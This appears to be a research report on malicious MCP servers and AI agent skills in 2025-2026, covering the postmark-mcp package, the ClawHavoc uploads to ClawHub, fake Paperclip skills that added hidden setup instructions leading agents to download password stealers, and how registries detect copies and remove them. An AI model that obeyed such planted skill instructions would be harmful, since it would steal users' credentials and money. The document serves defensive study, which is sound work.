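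Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were affected, a rough guess based on weekly downloads and an assumption that 20% of them were in active use. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi also says developers had come to trust postmark-mcp over fifteen clean versions, but if ThaiCERT's dates are right, the developer published all fifteen within about two days.

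Nobody seems to have recorded which directories kept listing postmark-mcp, or whether it was ever in the official registry. Any remaining listing would have pointed to a package that was no longer on npm, so most new installations would have failed. This supports the maintainers' argument that npm can do the most important part of a removal. But installed copies continued to forward emails, as Koi warned, and changing a directory's listing would not have stopped them. Shutting down the email address that received the forwarded messages would have helped every affected user at once.

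Directories also needed to know exactly which postmark-mcp to remove, because Postmark had a legitimate project with the same name on GitHub. By the morning of 26 September, OSV, a database of vulnerable and malicious open-source packages, had a public record of the malicious one. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) identifies the npm package and the version in which it became malicious, 1.0.16. An aggregator could have compared this record with the npm packages in its listings, without waiting for the MCP Registry's maintainers.

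### Malicious servers on other directories

The attackers in the main cases from 2026 didn't use npm or PyPI. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a fake version of a server that gives AI assistants access to data from Oura's health-tracking rings. The attackers used five GitHub accounts to make clean forks of the original so that it looked popular. They then published a copy containing a password stealer from another account and submitted it to MCP Market, a directory of MCP servers. Straiker published its findings on 5 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported later that month that MCP Market still listed the malicious copy.

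A larger campaign followed in the spring. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared in more than 600 listings on directories including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the repositories or the directories had found them automatically.

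Some of those directories had also copied the attackers' installation instructions. Glama's page for a fake Gmail server, for example, included a link to the malicious ZIP file on GitHub. Attackers who hosted the file outside GitHub could keep such a link working even after GitHub deleted their repository.

Neither Straiker nor Island says that these servers were in the official registry. If they weren't, its maintainers had no entry to mark as deleted. In that case, an aggregator that found a server on GitHub or accepted it from the attacker could have followed every recommendation in the maintainers' guide and still listed the malware. Island published the repositories' names and the hashes of their ZIP files, which the directories' staff could have used to search their own listings.

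*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) warns that a listing that stays up can also become dangerous again if an attacker registers the name of a deleted GitHub account and recreates the server there.

In November, the security company Apiiro described a campaign that spread malware through GitHub, without needing a package registry or an MCP directory. The attackers published two MCP servers disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges, and used fake stars and automated commits to raise them in GitHub's search results. One of the campaign's repositories came first in 18 of Apiiro's 54 test searches, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). Users had to download a server and add it to their agent's settings themselves. The malware then ran as soon as the agent started the server, before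 the agent used any of its tools.

Only GitHub could remove the originals. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the campaign had 36 live repositories when Apiiro described it, and that most of them posed as other kinds of software. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

### Why a remote server keeps working

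An agent connects to a remote MCP server at the address saved in its settings, without going through the directory where the user found it. If every directory deleted the server's listing, new users would have more trouble finding it, but existing users' agents would still connect.

The company that hosts the server can shut it down, and the company that manages its domain name can disable the address. A business can also block the address on its own network. These measures work even if the user does nothing. The attacker could move the server to a new address, but existing users' settings would still contain the old one.

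The makers of agent products could also block malicious addresses, much as Chrome blocks extensions. Their products would need to check a server's status when the agent connects, or regularly download a list of blocked addresses. The official registry publishes statuses that could be used to build such a list, but its maintainers want agent products to get their data from subregistries. If a subregistry dropped deleted servers without keeping a record, an agent could not distinguish a removed server from one the subregistry had never listed.

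Someone else can also take over a remote server's address after its operator abandons it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) describes a study by the security company OX of 15,465 listed MCP servers, some of which had expired domains. Anyone who bought one of those domains could run a new server at the same address and receive whatever existing users' agents sent there. The registry's maintainers could mark an abandoned server as deleted because it no longer worked, but that wouldn't remove its address from anyone's settings. Users might think a broken tool had started working again.

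## How have skill and plugin marketplaces responded to malicious uploads?

ClawHub keeps its own copies of the skills it lists, so its operators don't need help from GitHub or npm to stop people installing a malicious skill from ClawHub. They first had to do this on a large scale in early February 2026, after attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in a week. The operators removed most of them within days and have changed ClawHub's rules several times since.

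### ClawHavoc

The first of these skills, which posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, appeared on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company. The mass uploads began on 31 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) attributes 386 skills to seven accounts, 354 of them to one account, hightower6eu. Most of the skills had long, professional-looking documentation with instructions to install a helper program first. The helper was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

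On 1 February, Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov ran it with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills (12%). Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, and gave ClawHub's security team the full list.

Two days later, OpenClaw's community published a security advisory on GitHub, which said that a manual clean-up had removed the malicious skills. ClawHub had also deleted at least three of the accounts, including hightower6eu. But on 5 February, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills still available, all from an account called moonshine-100rze. They had 14,285 downloads between them. Antiy CERT attributes 60 malicious skills to that account in total, so the clean-up had apparently missed all of them.

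The deleted skills also stayed in ClawHub's public archive on GitHub. By 7 February, skills.sh was listing at least one skill directly from that archive (skills.sh, *clawhub skill scanner*, 2026). That skill was a security tool written in response to ClawHavoc, but a malicious skill in the archive could have reached skills.sh users the same way, even after ClawHub had deleted it.

### Why the counts differ

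Researchers published four different totals for malicious skills on ClawHub within about two weeks.

| Who counted | Date | Malicious skills | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | Skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Skills uploaded by seven accounts |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Everything malicious in ClawHub's history, from twelve accounts |
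| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Koi's updated total, after ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

Koi's first count is the lowest partly because the attackers were still uploading skills when Koi published it. Antiy CERT's is the highest because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. It also includes 390 from the account sakaen736jih, which doesn't appear in OpenSourceMalware's table. Antiy CERT counted "packages", so it may have counted several versions of one skill separately. That could help explain why it attributes 677 to hightower6eu, almost twice as many as OpenSourceMalware does.

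OpenSourceMalware gives 386 as both the total and the size of the second wave alone, which followed a first wave of 28. It also seems to have counted everything the attackers' accounts uploaded. Its table lists two malicious skills from the account danman60, but its notes describe one as "currently not malicious".

None of these totals shows how many malicious skills people could still install on a given day. Koi's 824 appears to be a running total, so it may include skills that ClawHub had deleted two weeks earlier.

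Someone who wanted to remove copies from another registry would need a list of the malicious skills. Koi published the names of all 341, but mostly without the accounts that uploaded them. Some names are ordinary words like "update", and others, such as "solana-07bcb", are hardly more informative, so a matching name alone would be a poor reason to delete a skill from another registry.

### How the skills came back

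The attackers made it pointless to remove skills one name at a time. OpenSourceMalware found 28 copies of one skill from hightower6eu, each named "auto-updater" followed by a few random characters. Koi found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's.

One of those imitations, called "clawhub", was gone by 3 February. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant, "clawdhub1", was still active after that, with nearly 100 installations. Deleting an account removes all of its skills at once, but the attackers had at least twelve accounts.

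Attackers also began posting malicious commands in ClawHub's comments after the clean-up, according to the security company PolySwarm. A registry that scans only skills would miss these commands.

### How ClawHub's rules changed

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill |
| Early February 2026 | Users could report skills, and ClawHub hid a skill after three people had reported it |
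| Early February 2026 | VirusTotal began scanning skills, and ClawHub blocked downloads of those it judged malicious |
| June 2026 | ClawHub began checking every skill before publication, with a scanner from NVIDIA among its tools |
| By late November 2026 | ClawHub had added a scanner from Tencent, and its description of the audit no longer included VirusTotal |

The account-age rule did little to stop ClawHavoc, since an attacker only has to open an account a week in advance. Reporting was a useful addition, but it was too slow for an attack of this size. According to Antiy CERT, each user could have up to 20 active reports. Hiding all 341 of the skills Koi found would have taken 1,023 reports, three for each skill, from at least 52 people. Moderators also deleted skills themselves.

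The three-report rule could also hurt honest authors, because three people could agree to report a competitor's skill and get it hidden. ClawHub's moderators can restore a hidden skill and ban people who abuse the reporting system.

Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported on the new scans on 9 February. OpenClaw describes how they work:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive, together with a file about the publisher and the version history, and computes a content hash for the whole archive.
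2. VirusTotal looks up the hash. If it has no analysis for that hash, ClawHub uploads the archive.
3. A language model reads the skill and its scripts and describes what they do.
4. ClawHub approves a harmless skill, adds a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. VirusTotal scans every active skill again each day.

Because the archive includes information about the publisher, the same malicious skill has a different hash when someone uploads it from another account. VirusTotal then has to analyse it from scratch and might reach a different verdict. A second hash that covered only the skill's own files would let ClawHub recognise exact copies.

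In February, ClawHub published skills before scanning them, so a few people might have installed a skill before the verdict. In June, OpenClaw announced that it would finish its checks before publication. An AI agent called ClawScan now reviews the results of several scanners, including NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated and actual behaviour. SkillSpector can't block a skill by itself; ClawScan makes the final judgement. ClawHub then publishes a "Skill Card" with the findings and the skill's origin.

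OpenClaw also published the scan results for 67,453 skills, which other registries can download. ClawScan had labeled 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. If 38% of skills carried a warning, users would probably learn to ignore it. The dataset is also of limited use for finding old copies because it covers only the latest public version of each skill. Most of the ClawHavoc skills were gone from ClawHub months earlier, so they are presumably missing.

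ClawHub's current labels may be an attempt to make the warnings more informative. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates what a skill can do from the advice given to users. For example, a skill that can post to someone's social media account might carry a medium risk level and the label "Review", which doesn't imply that it is malicious. Only the "Malicious" label comes with an instruction not to install the skill.

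The same page shows that ClawHub rejects any skill containing compiled Python files until Tencent fixes its scanner, which can't read them yet. This will annoy a few honest authors, but it is safer than publishing files that one of the scanners can't check. It's less clear why VirusTotal no longer appears on the list. In June, it had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, though ClawScan had received VirusTotal's results before classifying the skills. OpenClaw may still use VirusTotal without listing it.

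### Holds, bans and appeals

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how ClawHub responds after finding a problem. Moderators can put a single listing or a whole publisher on hold. A publisher's later uploads may then start out hidden, which would have helped against an account that kept uploading "auto-updater" under new names. For serious abuse, moderators can ban the account, cancel its access tokens and remove its listings. OpenClaw doesn't promise to warn first when the abuse is obvious.

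A banned ClawHub publisher can appeal through a form, and moderators can lift a hold if the scan result was wrong. When the scanner flags a version as malicious, the publisher can download the results, fix the problem and upload a new version. This is much more helpful to honest developers than Google's approach, which withholds the details from anyone accused of malware. But it also shows attackers what the scanner detected. ClawHub could reduce that risk by giving detailed results only to publishers with an established record and sending the rest to a moderator.

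### What got through between February and May

Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences. The team found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

| Skills | What they did |
|---|---|
| Two assistants for TradingView, a site for financial charts | Led users to install a password stealer for Macs |
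| omnicogg, which claimed to connect an agent to several online services | Installed the same malware as ClawHavoc |
| money-radar, a financial adviser | Recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission |
| letssendit, a cryptocurrency project | Had agents pool their users' money in a scheme to drive up the price of a token |

After Unit 42 reported five malicious skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. The registry has tens of thousands of skills, and Unit 42 doesn't say what share are malicious, so it's unclear how many others there were.

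The two TradingView skills, which one account published on 17 May, are the most worrying because they used the same kind of fake installation step as more than 300 earlier ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other. The attackers had changed the server and the malware, so a scanner that checked only for the old addresses and hashes would have missed these skills, but one that recognised the structure of the instructions should have caught them.

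omnicogg suggests that ClawHub's operators were also slow to use other people's research. The security company JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Here the delay came after detection. Either nobody had passed JFrog's finding to ClawHub's moderators, or they had not acted on it.

The server behind ClawHavoc was still running more than three months after Koi's report, and new skills were still using it. Copies in the archive, in its forks and on users' machines could therefore still deliver malware after the skills were deleted from ClawHub. If the server's hosting company had shut it down in February, many of those copies would have stopped working, at least on Macs. The attackers hosted the Windows malware on GitHub, which could have deleted it.

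The last two skills in the table are harder to classify. money-radar does not steal passwords, and many legitimate websites earn commissions from links. But Unit 42 objects that the skill presents advertising as expert advice and lets the publisher change the recommendations after installation. OpenClaw evidently agreed that this justified deleting it, though another registry's operators might reasonably have only added a warning.

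### The 157 malicious skills on two aggregators

The best evidence about how aggregators respond to reports comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another version of the study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. The researchers found 136 of the malicious skills on SkillsMP and 21 on skills.rest, and reported all 157 to the maintainers before publication.

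The maintainers removed 147 skills (93.6%) within 30 days and were still reviewing the other ten when the researchers submitted the paper. The current version reports that all 157 have been removed but doesn't date the last removals. Thirty days is an upper limit, and the maintainers may have removed many of the skills much sooner, but it is slow compared with PyPI, which handles most malware reports within a day.

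"Removed" most likely means the maintainers deleted the listings. Both registries mainly index skills that their authors keep on GitHub, so the files could have remained there.

Other registries would also have had trouble acting on the findings, because Liu and colleagues withheld the addresses of the malicious repositories to prevent misuse. They invited researchers who need the addresses to contact them. Withholding them is a reasonable precaution in a public paper, but it means that the operators of a third registry would have to learn of the study and then ask for the list. The researchers could have avoided this by sending the addresses privately to GitHub and the larger registries.

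The behaviour recorded in the researchers' tests is stronger evidence that the skills were malicious than the maintainers' decisions to remove them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation, since the maintainers could also consult user reports and each skill author's history. But a maintainer who trusts the researchers has little reason to repeat their work, and loses almost nothing by delisting an unknown author's skill.

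One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. Those 85 impersonated well-known brands and followed the same template, so once the maintainers had confirmed that a few were malicious, they could have removed the rest together.

### Skills that turned malicious after listing

In July 2026, an attacker on skills.sh waited until harmless skills had attracted users before adding malware to them, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

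| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker cloned Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name |
| 5 July | The clone's skills had their first recorded installations on skills.sh and were still identical to the originals |
| 11 July | The attacker added malicious instructions to the skills' setup guide, and the skills reached eighth place on the list of trending skills |
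| 13 July | The attacker published a malicious package on PyPI, which researchers spotted in under two hours |
| 20 July | The attacker published a second PyPI package, which researchers spotted within an hour |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs found the malicious skills |
| 2 August | Vercel removed the listings and GitHub removed the repositories |

An agent that followed the setup guide downloaded a program that searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and sent them to the attacker. The skills had gained a reputation while they were harmless and kept it when they changed. Vercel could prevent this by tying the installation count to a specific version of a skill, so that the count would restart from zero when the text changed. It could also hide a skill from the trending list until a scanner has checked the new version.

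The skills' counters showed a total of more than 1.7 million installations by 2 August, but Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the malware affected. The counters don't identify unique users, and the total adds together several skills from the same repository. Individual skills repeatedly showed close to 300,000 installations, so many people, or bots, may have installed the whole family at once. Some of the growth also looks suspicious, since one skill already had 2,264 installations three days after the attacker created the repository.

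The same attacker's uploads stayed up for hours on PyPI and for three weeks on skills.sh. Volunteers and companies inspect new PyPI packages as they arrive, and two of them, Amazon Inspector and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski, reported the attacker's first package. The malicious skills were harder for reviewers to notice because their main files looked normal and the harmful command was in a separate document, which the agent opened only when someone wanted to install Paperclip.

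Sharing the findings from PyPI might have shortened those three weeks. The first PyPI package sent stolen data to the same server that the skills used. If someone had given Vercel the server's address on 13 July, a simple text search of the listed skills would probably have found the malicious ones 20 days before their removal. A notice that named only the PyPI package would not have been enough, because the skills had different names and were in a different repository.

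Zenity Labs reported the skills to Vercel and GitHub, and both removed what they hosted within 12 hours. This prevented a repeat of the TrojanPony case, where a listing on skills.sh stayed up after the account behind it was gone. But Zenity Labs warns that copies may remain in other repositories, on aggregators and on users' machines.

### Who removes the installed copies?

For the most part, users have to remove installed copies of malicious skills themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who installed the fake Paperclip skills must delete them by hand. On its moderation page, ClawHub tells people not to install a hidden or quarantined skill, but doesn't mention copies they already have.

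Koi offered ClawHavoc's victims a free tool called Clawdex, which compares the skills on a user's machine with Koi's list of malicious ones. Clawdex is itself a skill that users can install from ClawHub. In a later scan, Koi found malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as security scanners, so a user who searched for such a tool might have installed more malware.

The makers of coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor are better placed to help because they control the program that loads a skill. Their marketplaces solve only part of the problem, since delisting a plugin from Cursor's marketplace or removing a marketplace from Claude Code doesn't affect a skill that someone copied from GitHub into a project folder.

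Companies that make AI agents also could not look up who has a malicious skill. According to Liu and colleagues, as of January 2026 none of them had an official central registry that covered every skill in use. The agent would have to check the skills on each machine against a list of malicious ones before loading them, wherever they came from. This check would also work on skills that users had written or edited themselves, and the agent's maker would not have to collect a list of everything on their machines.

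## How can registries recognise the same component under another name?

A list of malicious skills is useful only if software can check whether a given skill is on it. This is easy for an exact copy, but much harder after someone renames the skill, rewords its instructions or moves it to another account.

Suppose that the author of tidy-invoices, the invented skill that steals cloud passwords, started from an honest skill of the same name. The author kept its SKILL.md and added one harmful line to its script, rename.py. A registry has removed the malicious skill, and its operators are now looking for copies. GitHub has five related skills:

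- a fork under another account, with nothing changed
- a copy of the folder in a company's project
- a renamed copy, with "invoice-helper" as the name in SKILL.md and no other changes
- a rewritten copy, with a new name, reworded instructions and a script that sends the passwords to a different address
- the honest original

The operators want to find the four malicious copies and leave the honest original alone.

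| What they search for | Fork | Project copy | Renamed copy | Rewritten copy | Honest original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and name | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Left alone |
| Name only | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Matched by mistake |
| Package URL | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Left alone |
| Git commit | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Left alone |
| Hash of SKILL.md | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Matched by mistake |
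| Hash of rename.py | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Left alone |
| Hash of the whole folder | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Left alone |
| Similar text in SKILL.md | Found | Found | Found | Probably found | Matched by mistake |

### Names, publishers and package URLs

Names are poor identifiers because so many skills share them. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,434,046 skills listed on SkillsMP and found that 58.73% shared a name with at least one other. Of the shared names, 99.31% belonged to skills with different contents. A registry that removed every skill with the same name as a reported one would often remove the wrong skills, and an attacker could avoid removal by changing a word in the name.

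A name can still be a good starting point for a search. Jia and colleagues used published reports of malicious skills to find copies of clawhub1, a fake ClawHub tool, in another account's repository. They checked the copies by hand and reported them to the developer.

Searching by account finds everything an attacker uploaded from it, whatever the skills are called. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from registries and sharing sites, and 81% came from two accounts. But one cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominates that collection, and other attackers may spread their uploads across more accounts. Removing everything from an account would also be a mistake if the attacker had hijacked it from an honest developer, as in TrojanPony.

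A package URL is a standard way to record which service a package comes from, its name and, optionally, its version. The malicious release of postmark-mcp would be `pkg:npm/postmark-mcp@1.0.16`. The service name should prevent confusion with Postmark's own project on GitHub. The same package URL also works for copies on npm's mirrors, which keep the name and version. An attacker can avoid a match by publishing the code under a new name. A package URL without a version would also match the harmless earlier releases. For a skill on GitHub, the package URL contains the account and repository, so it doesn't match copies in other repositories.

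### Commits and hashes

Git computes each commit's ID from the contents of the whole repository, the earlier history and details such as the author and date. Forks keep these IDs, so GitHub could search for the commit that added the password-stealing line and find every fork that includes it. But the search would miss copies made by a developer who adds the folder to another project or an attacker who uploads the files as a new repository, because both create a new commit with a different ID. It can also match a fork that is now safe, because the old commit stays in the fork's history after the owner deletes the skill.

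A file's content hash is the same wherever the file is and whoever published it, but the operators have to choose the right file to list. In the example, the hash of SKILL.md matches the legitimate original and misses the renamed copy. The hash of rename.py matches the copy but not the original, because the harmful line is in that file. If the operators listed a harmless file by mistake, such as a standard licence, its hash could match thousands of legitimate skills.

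A file's hash matches only exact copies, so even a tiny change prevents a match. Guo and colleagues found a malicious calculator skill with nearly the same code as a malicious PyPI package. Both opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the machine, and only the attacker's address differed. A registry could catch such copies by comparing the code that opens the connection with the addresses blanked out, though an attacker could then make some other small change.

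To compute a hash for a whole folder, a program can hash each file, list the results beside the files' paths, and then hash the list:

```text
SKILL.md             9f2c...
scripts/rename.py    41ab...

Whole folder         c07e...
```

If two folders have the same hash, their files are identical. This makes a folder hash good evidence for automatic removal, but adding even an empty file changes it. Git already computes a similar hash for every folder, so GitHub's staff could probably build a search for exact copies of a skill without rereading every file.

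A matching SKILL.md is much weaker evidence. *GitSkills* groups identical SKILL.md files but includes the other files from only one folder in each group, and the remaining folders may contain different scripts. The dataset therefore can't show how often attackers have added a malicious script alongside a harmless SKILL.md.

Exact hashes are the safest choice for blocking without human review. VirusTotal (2026) offers an agent plugin that can block malicious files outright, but only if it has already flagged the exact hash, so an edited copy would get through.

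### How SkillReuse compares two skills

To find edited copies, a program has to measure how similar two skills are. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a clone detector for this called SkillReuse. It works in four steps:

1. It splits each SKILL.md into the metadata in its header, the instructions in prose and any blocks of code.
2. It turns each part into a list of 256 numbers that represents the words in it. Words that are rare across all skills count for more than common ones.
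3. It compares the corresponding parts of the two skills. A score near 1 means that the parts are almost the same, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common.
4. It combines these scores with two others, one for the whole text and one for the file's structure, such as its length and number of code blocks.

The last step uses logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability. Let $m$, $p$ and $c$ be the scores for metadata, prose and code, $t$ the score for the whole text and $s$ the score for structure. SkillReuse computes

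$$z = b + w_1t + w_2m + w_3p + w_4c + w_5mp + w_6pc + w_7mc + w_8s$$

and converts the result into the probability that the skills are clones:

$$P(\text{clone}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues fitted the constant $b$ and the eight weights to pairs of skills for which they already knew the answer. The products, such as $mp$, let the model give extra weight when two parts match at once.

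One real pair of skills shows why it helps to compare more than code. A developer adapted a skill for testing whether a website lets users see each other's data, moving its 26 code blocks into separate files and replacing the instructions with links to those files. The new SKILL.md had no code, so the code score was 0, and a program that compared only code would have missed the connection. SkillReuse could still use the metadata score of about 0.95, the prose score of about 0.60, and their product, 0.57.

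SkillReuse also gives a score of 0 when one skill has no code, so it has to rely on the other scores to tell missing code from completely different code.

### How accurate it is

Zhu and colleagues tested SkillReuse on 300 pairs of skills, half of them clones. They took 75 clone pairs from GitHub forks and made the other 75 by altering real skills, for example by removing code or having a language model rewrite the text. In 100 of the 150 unrelated pairs, both skills were in the same category, such as two skills for managing the same kind of server.

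SkillReuse was compared with two simpler methods. TF-IDF compares the words in two files and gives rare words more weight, while MinHash compares short runs of characters. Precision is the share of reported clones that really are clones.

| Method | Clone pairs found, out of 150 | Unrelated pairs reported as clones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReuse | 139 | 7 | 0.952 |
| TF-IDF | 130 | 15 | 0.897 |
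| MinHash | 101 | 4 | 0.962 |

MinHash was slightly more precise, but it missed about a third of the clones. All 11 clones that SkillReuse missed had substantial changes to both their prose and code. An attacker trying to avoid detection would probably make similar changes.

The test is a weaker measure of mistaken matches. Zhu and colleagues chose the 100 harder unrelated pairs from those with moderate similarity, between 0.15 and 0.45. This left out unrelated skills that happen to look very similar, which SkillReuse would be most likely to confuse. In a larger test of 450 pairs, precision fell to 0.888.

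A real registry also has far more unrelated pairs than clones. SkillReuse scored about 5 billion pairs from SkillsMP and reported 1.06 million as clones. If it mistook one unrelated pair in 10,000 for a clone, it would produce about 500,000 false matches, nearly half of the reported clones. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter threshold for this analysis, which gave a precision of about 98% on the test pairs. But that test had too few unrelated pairs to measure an error rate as low as one in 10,000.

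### What it found on SkillsMP

Among 137,470 skills, exact hashing found 20,016 redundant entries, meaning those left over after keeping one copy of each file. SkillReuse found 81,427 by grouping skills connected through clone pairs. Of the clone pairs it found, 95.3% were between skills from different authors.

The count of 81,427 redundant entries is probably much too high. The largest group, with 61,651 skills, accounts for about three quarters of them, and these surely aren't all versions of one skill. If skill A resembles B, and B resembles C, SkillReuse puts all three in one group even when A and C have little in common. A few mistaken matches can therefore join large groups that should be separate. Someone investigating a malicious skill should look at the skills that match it directly, rather than everything in its group.

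Exact hashing may also be more useful for some collections than for others. Zhu and colleagues found that 14.6% of the skills they analysed were exact duplicates, but Jia and colleagues found that only 0.52% of records were identical in a later, much larger snapshot of SkillsMP. The reason for this large difference is unclear, though SkillsMP may have started filtering out duplicates.

### Why a match is not enough for removal

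Zhu and colleagues also tested whether SkillReuse could find skills related to a suspicious one. They searched SKILL.md files for six kinds of risky code, including hardcoded passwords and commands that give someone else control of a machine, and flagged 938 skills. SkillReuse found 16,587 clone links from these to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors.

The related skill contained the same kind of risky code in only 2,676 of these links, or 16%. The paper's introduction describes the 2,676 as skills, but the detailed results count them as links, so the number of distinct skills may be lower.

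A registry should treat the 6,376 skills as candidates for review. The original 938 were not confirmed malware, and many probably teach legitimate security testing, which often requires examples of attacks. One skill, "Linux Privilege Escalation", had 22 clones, and eight of them also contained code for taking remote control of a machine. Removing all 22 would delete 14 skills without that code, and the other eight might be legitimate too.

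SkillReuse can still save reviewers a lot of time. It narrows 137,470 skills to a few thousand, or to 22 if reviewers start from a single skill. They can then check each candidate for the harmful part.

### When the match is the honest original

The hardest case is a malicious skill that keeps almost all of a legitimate skill's text, because a similarity search then also leads to the innocent author. Attackers have good reason to copy this way, since people will only keep using a skill that works. Island found that the attackers behind the fake skills and MCP servers it studied had copied other people's projects and created developer profiles that resembled real ones.

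Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with confirmed malware. They decoded hidden installation commands and identified 22 skills that installed the ClawHavoc password stealer. The closest relatives of these skills had clone scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but most did not contain the malware, and only three clone links led to a skill that did. If a registry had automatically removed everything with a score above 0.9, most of the skills it removed in this case would have been harmless.

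Raising the threshold would not solve this. An attacker can change a single command in a long skill, so the malicious version may be more similar to the legitimate original than to another malicious copy.

SkillReuse probably can't distinguish the two when the malware is in a separate file, because it reads only SKILL.md. This is an inference from how it works, as Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a case. In the tidy-invoices example, it would compare two identical files and give them the highest possible similarity scores. The same would happen with a TrojanPony fake if the attacker had left the original SKILL.md unchanged. Registries therefore need to compare scripts and other bundled files separately.

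Reviewers can start by comparing the two folders file by file. For tidy-invoices, this would quickly reveal the extra line in rename.py. They should then check each related skill for that line or code that does the same thing, and clear those that have neither.

Dates can help registries work out which skill came first, but they don't prove that either is safe. Git dates are easy to fake, and an attacker might copy an obscure skill before any registry has listed the original. Even an exact match can point to an honest author if the copy hasn't turned malicious yet. The fake Paperclip skills on skills.sh were identical to the real ones until 11 July, so a folder hash recorded before then would have matched both.

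### Harm outside the files

Sometimes a skill's files are harmless but mention a harmful website. Documentation writers often make up a web address as an example, and somebody else may later register it.

The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes one such case, which the security company Manifold Security discovered. The repositories that reference the website include skills and documentation for MCP servers. Since at least June, the website had shown Windows users a fake security check, which copied a command to their clipboard and told them to run it. The command fetched and ran a script from another server. Mac users saw an error message telling them to use a Windows PC.

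Two days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that Manifold Security had found more placeholder domains with this problem. The domains appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub, and redirected some visitors to scams.

Comparing files can't detect this kind of change, because the skill's hash doesn't change when someone registers the domain. A scanner that visits the website may also see a harmless page. To check the link properly, a registry would have to open it from several kinds of computer and repeat the check after listing the skill.

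In these cases, the takedown needs to target the domain. The developers of the 349 skills had probably just chosen a plausible-looking example, so removing their skills would punish them for somebody else's scam. It would also leave the same addresses in hundreds of thousands of other files. If the companies that manage the domain names disabled them, all of those links would stop leading to the scams, including those in private repositories and on users' machines.

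Until that happens, registries can search their skills for the domains and warn users. The Hacker News reports that Google Safe Browsing had flagged the domain in the first case, but an agent that opens a page with its own tools may not check that list. Registries could also ask authors to use example.com, which is permanently reserved for documentation.

A web address can also help investigators connect malicious skills. Zhu and colleagues linked their 22 malicious skills to ClawHavoc by checking the decoded commands for the campaign server's published address. A text comparison could miss this link if the skills had little else in common. For a remote MCP server, the address may be the only thing a registry can compare, because the registry can't see the server's code.

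A search by address has to use the full address of the malicious file or page, because attackers often put malware on GitHub or another large hosting service, and blocking the whole domain would affect many legitimate skills. However, attackers can easily change the full address.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a security company's demonstration in which the content behind a skill's link changed after the skill had passed every check. The owner of a website can also change. *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that people re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, and that attackers used some of them for scams and malware. Disabling a malicious domain may therefore be only a temporary fix, since someone else could register it once it expires. Even after a domain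 is disabled, authors should replace its address in their skills.

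## What should a shared removal notice contain, and how should it travel?

After a registry's staff remove a malicious skill and work out how to recognise its copies, they still have to tell the people who can delete them. Currently, researchers usually do this by writing to each registry separately. One removal notice that every registry's software could read would be faster, and agent products could use it to find installed copies.

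### Phishing companies that didn't share their lists

The best measurement of what happens without sharing comes from phishing takedowns and is almost twenty years old. Banks hire takedown companies to remove phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton repeatedly found that these sites lasted a few days on average, although the companies said they could remove them within hours.

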